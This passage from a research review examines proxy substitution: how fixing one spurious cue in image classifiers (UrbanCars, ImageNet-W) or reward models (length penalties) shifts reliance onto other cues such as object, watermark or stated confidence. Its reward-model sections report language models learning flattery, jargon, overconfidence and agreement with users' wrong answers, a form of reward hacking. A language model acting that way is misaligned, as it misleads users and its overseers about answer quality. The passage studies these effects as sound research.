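| Standard training | | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of pictures | −12.6 | −9.3 |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one picture into another | −45.0 | −4.8 |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of a picture | −15.8 | −10.4 |
| AugMix | Combines distorted copies of a picture | −10.3 | −12.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | Penalizes large outputs | −15.0 | −3.6 |
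| CF+F | Greys out the car, or replaces its surroundings with noise | −16.0 | +0.4 |
| LfF | Favours pictures that a deliberately biased network finds hard | −11.6 | −18.4 |
| JTT, 1 epoch | Favours pictures that a briefly trained network gets wrong | −8.1 | −13.3 |
| JTT, 2 epochs | Same, with longer first training | −23.3 | −5.3 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | Infers groups from a briefly trained network | −4.2 | −24.7 |
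| EIIL, 2 epochs | Same, with longer first training | −21.5 | −6.8 |
| DebiAN | Trains a second network to find proxies | −14.9 | −10.5 |

Mixup, spectral decoupling and DebiAN did not widen either gap, though DebiAN barely narrowed them. Li and colleagues counted Cutout, AugMix and CF+F among the methods that amplify a proxy, but each increase was under one point and could easily be chance.

CutMix tripled the background gap. It labels a combined picture by the share of its area that comes from each source. Li and colleagues suggested that this favours the background because the background usually fills more of the picture than the car.

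The results of JTT and EIIL can depend on how long their first network is trained. Both methods train a network briefly and use its mistakes to find misleading pictures. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes therefore mostly revealed its reliance on the background, and both methods narrowed the background gap but widened the object gap. After two epochs, the network relied less on the background and more on the object, and the methods instead narrowed the object gap and widened the background gap. Adding a second biased network to LfF, so that each might learn a different proxy, did not help.

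### Watermarks on cartons

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains unintended proxies. Li and colleagues found that many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the name of a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. The team made a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a translucent watermark to every validation photograph.

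A standard ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of the original photographs correctly but only 49.4% of the watermarked ones, often calling other objects cartons. The watermark raised its accuracy on actual cartons by 40 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this increase the carton gap and the drop in accuracy across all classes the ImageNet-W gap. Larger networks and those with more training data usually had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

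The two gaps can disagree about whether a remedy has amplified the watermark. One of the networks had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks, which makes texture a poor guide to the class:

| | Standard training | Style-transfer training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without watermarks | 76.1% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet-W gap | −26.7 | −17.3 |
| Carton gap | +40 | +52 |
| Rise in average probability of "carton", all classes | 7.56 points | 4.91 points |

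The style-transfer network relies more on the watermark than the standard network does when measured by the carton gap, but less when measured by the ImageNet-W gap. Its lower starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the ImageNet-W result, since it lost 29% of its correct answers while the standard network lost 35%. The validation set has only 50 carton photographs, so the difference between carton gaps of +40 and +52 comes from six of them.

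For a closer comparison, Li and colleagues kept a standard network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer on both original and altered photographs. The background gap here is the drop in accuracy when an object moves from a background typical of its class to a random one, and the texture gap is the drop in accuracy on repainted photographs.

| Last-layer training | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
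|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Added watermarks | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Changed texture | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Changed background | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

Each alteration narrowed the gap for the proxy it targeted. Altering texture or background widened the carton gap, and adding watermarks slightly widened the background gap. The carton gap plausibly widened because style transfer can make a watermark's outline stand out more, and background replacement leaves a watermark on top of the object. But the carton gap grew by only three photographs, and the ImageNet-W gap hardly changed. This is much weaker evidence of amplification than the UrbanCars results.

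*MiMu* (2025) added proxies rather than removing them. Networks that could use only the background as a proxy generalized worst, those that could use only a watermark generalized better, and those that could use both fell in between. *MiMu* interprets this as the watermark reducing reliance on the background. If so, removing the watermark should increase that reliance again, as models of competing cues predict.

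### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a remedy for several proxies at once. For each known proxy, it alters training pictures so that the proxy no longer matches the label. In UrbanCars, it pastes a car and its object onto a background from the other class, or puts an object from the other class beside the car.

The method trains one last layer on the original pictures and a separate one on each kind of altered picture, all using the same features. A single last layer trained on all of these pictures would have to handle alterations that can work against each other, as when style transfer emphasizes a watermark. Another small classifier learns to recognize which alteration a picture has, and at test time its output sets the weight of each last layer.

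On UrbanCars, the ensemble had a background gap of −2.1, an object gap of −2.7 and a combined gap of −5.9, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it narrowed the watermark, texture and background gaps together. Replacing the classifier that weights the last layers with a plain average on ImageNet increased the ImageNet-W gap from −6.18 to −17.77 and the carton gap from +10 to +36.

To use the method, the designer has to know which kinds of proxy exist and how to alter them, but doesn't need a label for each picture's proxies. For UrbanCars, the researchers also used exact outlines of every car and object. They acknowledged that the ensemble may amplify proxies that nobody has identified.

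### Later remedies

More recent work has reduced the need for labels. *Sebra* had gaps of −6.54 and −7.84 on UrbanCars without any labels for the proxies, so it narrowed both. Others report the accuracy of the worst group. The figures below come from different networks and training procedures, so they show roughly what each remedy can achieve, not which is best:

| Remedy | What the designer supplies | Worst-group accuracy |
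|---|---|---|
| Domain Independent | Labels for both proxies | 86.1% |
| BAdd | Labels for both proxies | 84.6% |
| MAVias | No proxy labels | 80.8% |
| PEEL | Exact edits for both proxies | 94.1% |
| PEEL with generated edits | No list of proxies | 72.0% |
| Linear map on CLIP features | No proxy labels | 81.2% |

The first three results come from *VB-Mitigator*, in which Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) reran 12 remedies with five seeds each. BAdd feeds information about the proxies into the network during training so that the network has less need to learn them itself. MAVias uses other AI models to describe each picture and penalizes reliance on whatever seems irrelevant to the class. Group DRO reached only 20.0% in these runs, with a spread of 14 points, while Alavi obtained 80.5% with it, so the training procedure evidently matters a great deal. Sarridis and colleagues did not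 report separate gaps for the background and the object, so their results cannot show whether any remedy shifted reliance between them.

Alavi's method, PEEL, edits one suspected proxy at a time, measures how much the network's output changes, and retrains the network with the influential proxies randomized. It then tests the retrained network, so it can catch a proxy that becomes noticeable only after the first round. With exact edits, PEEL brought all three UrbanCars gaps close to zero, while JTT again narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap. When AI models had to propose and make the edits, accuracy was much lower, mainly because many edits failed to change the proxy.

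In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on fixed features from CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions. The classifier got 38.7% of its worst UrbanCars group right. Several existing methods use a language model to name likely proxies, then remove the matching directions from the features. With PRISM, one of these methods, worst-group accuracy fell to 3.2%. Even when the researchers supplied the two real proxies, it was only 17.7%.

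Mertia and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the background and object directions, so that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. But PRISM also reduced the classifier's accuracy, both overall and when either proxy was misleading. This pattern fits general damage to the features at least as well as a shift from one proxy to the other.

Their own remedy identifies pairs of pictures that CLIP rates as very similar even though the cars belong to different classes. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared a background type or an object type, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. Training the model to push these pairs apart and pull dissimilar pictures of the same class together raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%, without anyone naming a proxy. However, the method depends on exceptions in the training data. If every urban car had an urban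 background and every country car a country one, no pair from different classes would share a background, and the method could not detect that proxy.

Reliance on a proxy can also come from earlier training. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested a smaller version of CLIP on UrbanCars without training it on the dataset. The model's accuracy still fell from 79.6% to 36.4% when the background was misleading.

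### From pictures to agents

Accounting for other cues also matters when testing agents, because scattering the cheese can expose a mouse's existing attraction to yellow. A test could place a yellow ball in the same direction as the corner, then in the opposite direction, and average the two results, as was done for UrbanCars.

The effect of a given share of exceptions is less likely to carry over from classifiers to agents. A classifier trains on every picture in its dataset regardless of its answers, so it keeps seeing the 5% with a misleading background. An agent's moves affect what it sees next, so the more consistently a mouse goes to the corner, the less it learns from levels where going there is wrong.

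Classifiers and agents also learn differently from mistakes. A classifier that gets a picture wrong receives the correct label, whereas a mouse that goes to a yellow ball instead of a red wedge receives no reward and no sign that the wedge would have earned one. An agent might therefore learn less from exceptions than a classifier does, although placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change the CoinRun agents' behaviour considerably.

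An experiment could separate the effect of an agent choosing its own data from the effect of randomizing the cheese's position. One group of mice would learn by moving through mazes, and another by imitating recordings of a mouse that always finds the cheese. Within each group, some mice would train with the cheese always in the corner and others with it scattered. If scattering the cheese increased reliance on yellow only in the mice that made their own moves, the results for classifiers would be a poor basis for predicting how agents behave.

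## Text classifiers and reward models: breaking one correlation in the training data

When Li and colleagues reduced image classifiers' reliance on one misleading cue, accuracy often fell on pictures where another cue was misleading. Language models also learn cues that merely correlate with the right answer, and researchers have tried to break these correlations by editing texts or adjusting scores. Few have measured reliance on a second cue before and after the change, and those who did found that it rose for some cues and fell or stayed level for others.

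### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two texts that differ in one feature. If the editor changes the feature that determines the label, and updates the label to match, only that feature predicts the label within the pair, because the rest of the text appears once with each label. If the editor instead changes an unwanted cue and keeps the label, the pair weakens the link between that cue and the label, much as scattering the cheese weakened the link between position and reward. Other cues still predict the label as well as before, so proxy substitution is mainly a risk with this second kind of edit.

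Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied edits that isolate the intended feature. Their classifiers had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It implies the second sentence, that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence produces a contradiction, but so would changing "two" to "three". A classifier trained on many edited verbs and no edited numbers could learn to ignore numbers.

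Joshi and He showed this in a linear model. Each label *y* is +1 or −1, and each feature has an average value of *y*μ, so every feature predicts the label. An edit flips the label and shifts each edited feature by −2*y*μ, which moves its average to the one for the opposite label. If the edits shift all the intended features, the trained model gives the unwanted cues a weight of zero, without anyone having to identify them. If the edits shift only some of the intended features, the rest also get a weight of zero, because the model cannot distinguish them from unwanted cues. When the edited features carry a small enough part of the signal, the model does worse than one trained without edits.

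To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted edits that people had written by type. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 examples plus an edited version of each, or on 1,400 ordinary examples, with five seeds. These are the accuracies on new edited examples:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
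| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but hurt with the other two types of edit. Training on replaced phrases, a broad category that overlaps with replaced words, transferred much better. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. So models sometimes, but not always, neglect the features that the edits don't change.

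Classifiers trained on the edited data probably relied more on one unwanted cue, negation words such as "not". In the ordinary data, most second sentences with a negation word contradicted the first, and the edits strengthened this link. On examples with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. This isn't proxy substitution, because the edits had made negation words a better predictor of the label. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and implication, but both groups of classifiers got fewer than 10% of examples right where shared words suggested the wrong label, which left little room for a difference.

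An earlier study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), found that training on edited examples was no better than training on a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust to difficult examples.

### Reward models and their unwanted cues

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The probability that one answer is better than another is predicted from the difference between their scores, with the same formula that Brown and Young used for pairs of objects. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, or use the scores to choose good and bad examples for it to learn from.

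The reward in CoinRun was always correct, but a reward model is a network that may rely on the wrong cues, and the language model trained with it learns to produce those cues. A fix for one cue can therefore affect how much the reward model relies on another, how much of that other cue the language model produces, or both.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how reward models respond to five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a cue, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. On average, four reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Both the reward models and people strongly favoured lists.

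*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models also favoured confident answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions that each model otherwise got right.

### Fixes tested on one cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model's preference for the five cues. For each cue, they took training pairs in which neither answer had it and added it to the worse answer. This links the cue with bad answers, rather than only breaking its link with good ones. After further training, the share of pairs in which the reward model favoured the cue fell by 29.8 percentage points for vagueness, 25.8 for jargon, 15.2 for length, 10.0 for lists and 7.9 for flattery. The changes for lists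 and flattery could be due to chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had five fixes and tests for five cues, but they reported only each fix's effect on its own cue, which gives five of the 25 possible results. A combined fix for length, jargon and vagueness reduced all three, but they didn't report its effect on lists or flattery. These experiments therefore don't show whether correcting one cue strengthens another.

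Causal reward modelling aims for a reward that stays the same when only an unwanted factor, such as length, changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as *r*(*T*(*z*)) = *r*(*T*(*z*′)), where *T*(*z*) is the question and answer as they would be if the factor had the value *z*. The condition limits reliance only on that factor. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports lower sensitivity to length in mathematics and to flattery in dialogue, but tests each factor only in that setting.

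This gap is common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 studies of such fixes, and only three reported any further feature of the trained models' answers. All three reported length, and one also reported refusals.

### Shorter answers and formatting

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did compare other cues before and after fixing length. They applied two length fixes to two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. One fix subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. The other estimates the usual relationship between score and length, then subtracts that estimate. Shinoda and colleagues used each version to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained the language model Gemma 2 on those choices. Its answers to a set of test questions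 then had these average features:

| Reward model | Length fix | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 1,538 | 8.62 | 21.22 | 0.50 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 18.30 | 0.66 |
| GRM | Estimated penalty | 1,446 | 8.40 | 19.98 | 0.62 |
| FsfairX | None | 1,612 | 7.85 | 18.64 | 0.24 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 1,346 | 6.65 | 15.25 | 0.24 |
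| FsfairX | Estimated penalty | 1,289 | 6.20 | 14.20 | 0.20 |

Answers had fewer paragraph breaks and less bold text in all four comparisons, mostly because they were shorter. The fixed penalty raised the number of bold markers per 1,000 characters from 13.8 to 15.3 with GRM and lowered it from 11.6 to 11.3 with FsfairX. A fourth cue, word overlap between the question and the answer, barely changed.

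Exclamation marks rose with GRM but not with FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues call the rise an amplification, but it is at most 0.16 marks per answer, and they give no margin of error. The rise also occurred even though the language model's training examples favoured exclamation marks less with the fixed penalty than without it. Where two answers differed in exclamation marks, GRM chose the one with more of them 67.6% of the time without the penalty and 59.0% of the time with it.

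Neither fix could have made the reward model itself rely more on exclamation marks, at least when length stays the same. Each fix subtracts the same amount from two equally long answers, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. When the answers differ in length, either fix can still change which one scores higher by removing the accidental support that Alavi described.

### Shorter answers and stated confidence

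Lamparth and colleagues applied a length penalty while a language model was training. They trained Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, against a fixed reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Each setting had four runs, and only the penalty differed between settings:

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
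| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers that became wrong after the user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, stated confidence rose significantly and trivia accuracy fell. Flattery, measured in the last row, did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues concluded that the penalty had redirected training from length to confidence. They found no such rise without the penalty, so ordinary training against the reward model does not explain the increase.

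The comparison is well matched, but the evidence for a shift to confidence is modest. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but just 4 points of the increase came from higher confidence, while 15 came from lower accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work towards the right answer. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether reliance on confidence rose.

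### Why some cues fall and others rise

A mathematical model in the same paper suggests why a length fix might reduce formatting but increase confidence. The features of the starting model's answers follow bell curves, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. A second term, with strength β, penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model. Suppose length and another feature each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. After training, the other feature's average is

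(its own weight + ρ × the weight on length) / β

If β and both weights are 1, setting the weight on length to zero has these effects:

| Correlation with length | Other feature's average before | After |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The other feature's weight stays at 1, so its average can rise even though its direct effect on the reward is unchanged. Long answers tend to have more paragraph breaks and bold text, so both should become less common when length no longer raises the reward. Confidence should rise if uncertain answers tend to be longer, as research cited by Lamparth and colleagues suggests. A penalty strong enough to make longer answers score lower would increase both effects.

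The effect of a length penalty on flattery is harder to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controls for the model and the question. A separate yes-or-no measure of the models' verdicts showed no reliable link with length. A length penalty might therefore increase one kind of flattery without affecting the other, and the training experiment measured neither kind.

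Lamparth and colleagues' term "bias substitution" is broader than proxy substitution. It covers any change in another unwanted cue, up or down, if the true reward does not improve. In the example they use to prove their main theorem, the second cue falls. The theorem shows that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful fix from a harmful one, because the result of a fix depends on correlations in the starting model's answers.

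### Length bias that survives or reverses

A fix can also fail on the cue it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested the estimated length penalty on five reward models, using 64 answers to each question. Across all answers, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five reward models then tended to score shorter answers higher. The correlation within a question matters more for training, which usually compares answers to the same question.

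Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in newer reward models whose developers had selected training data to reduce length bias. Some of these models still relied on length but favoured short answers, choosing a short wrong answer over a correct one more often when the correct answer was long.
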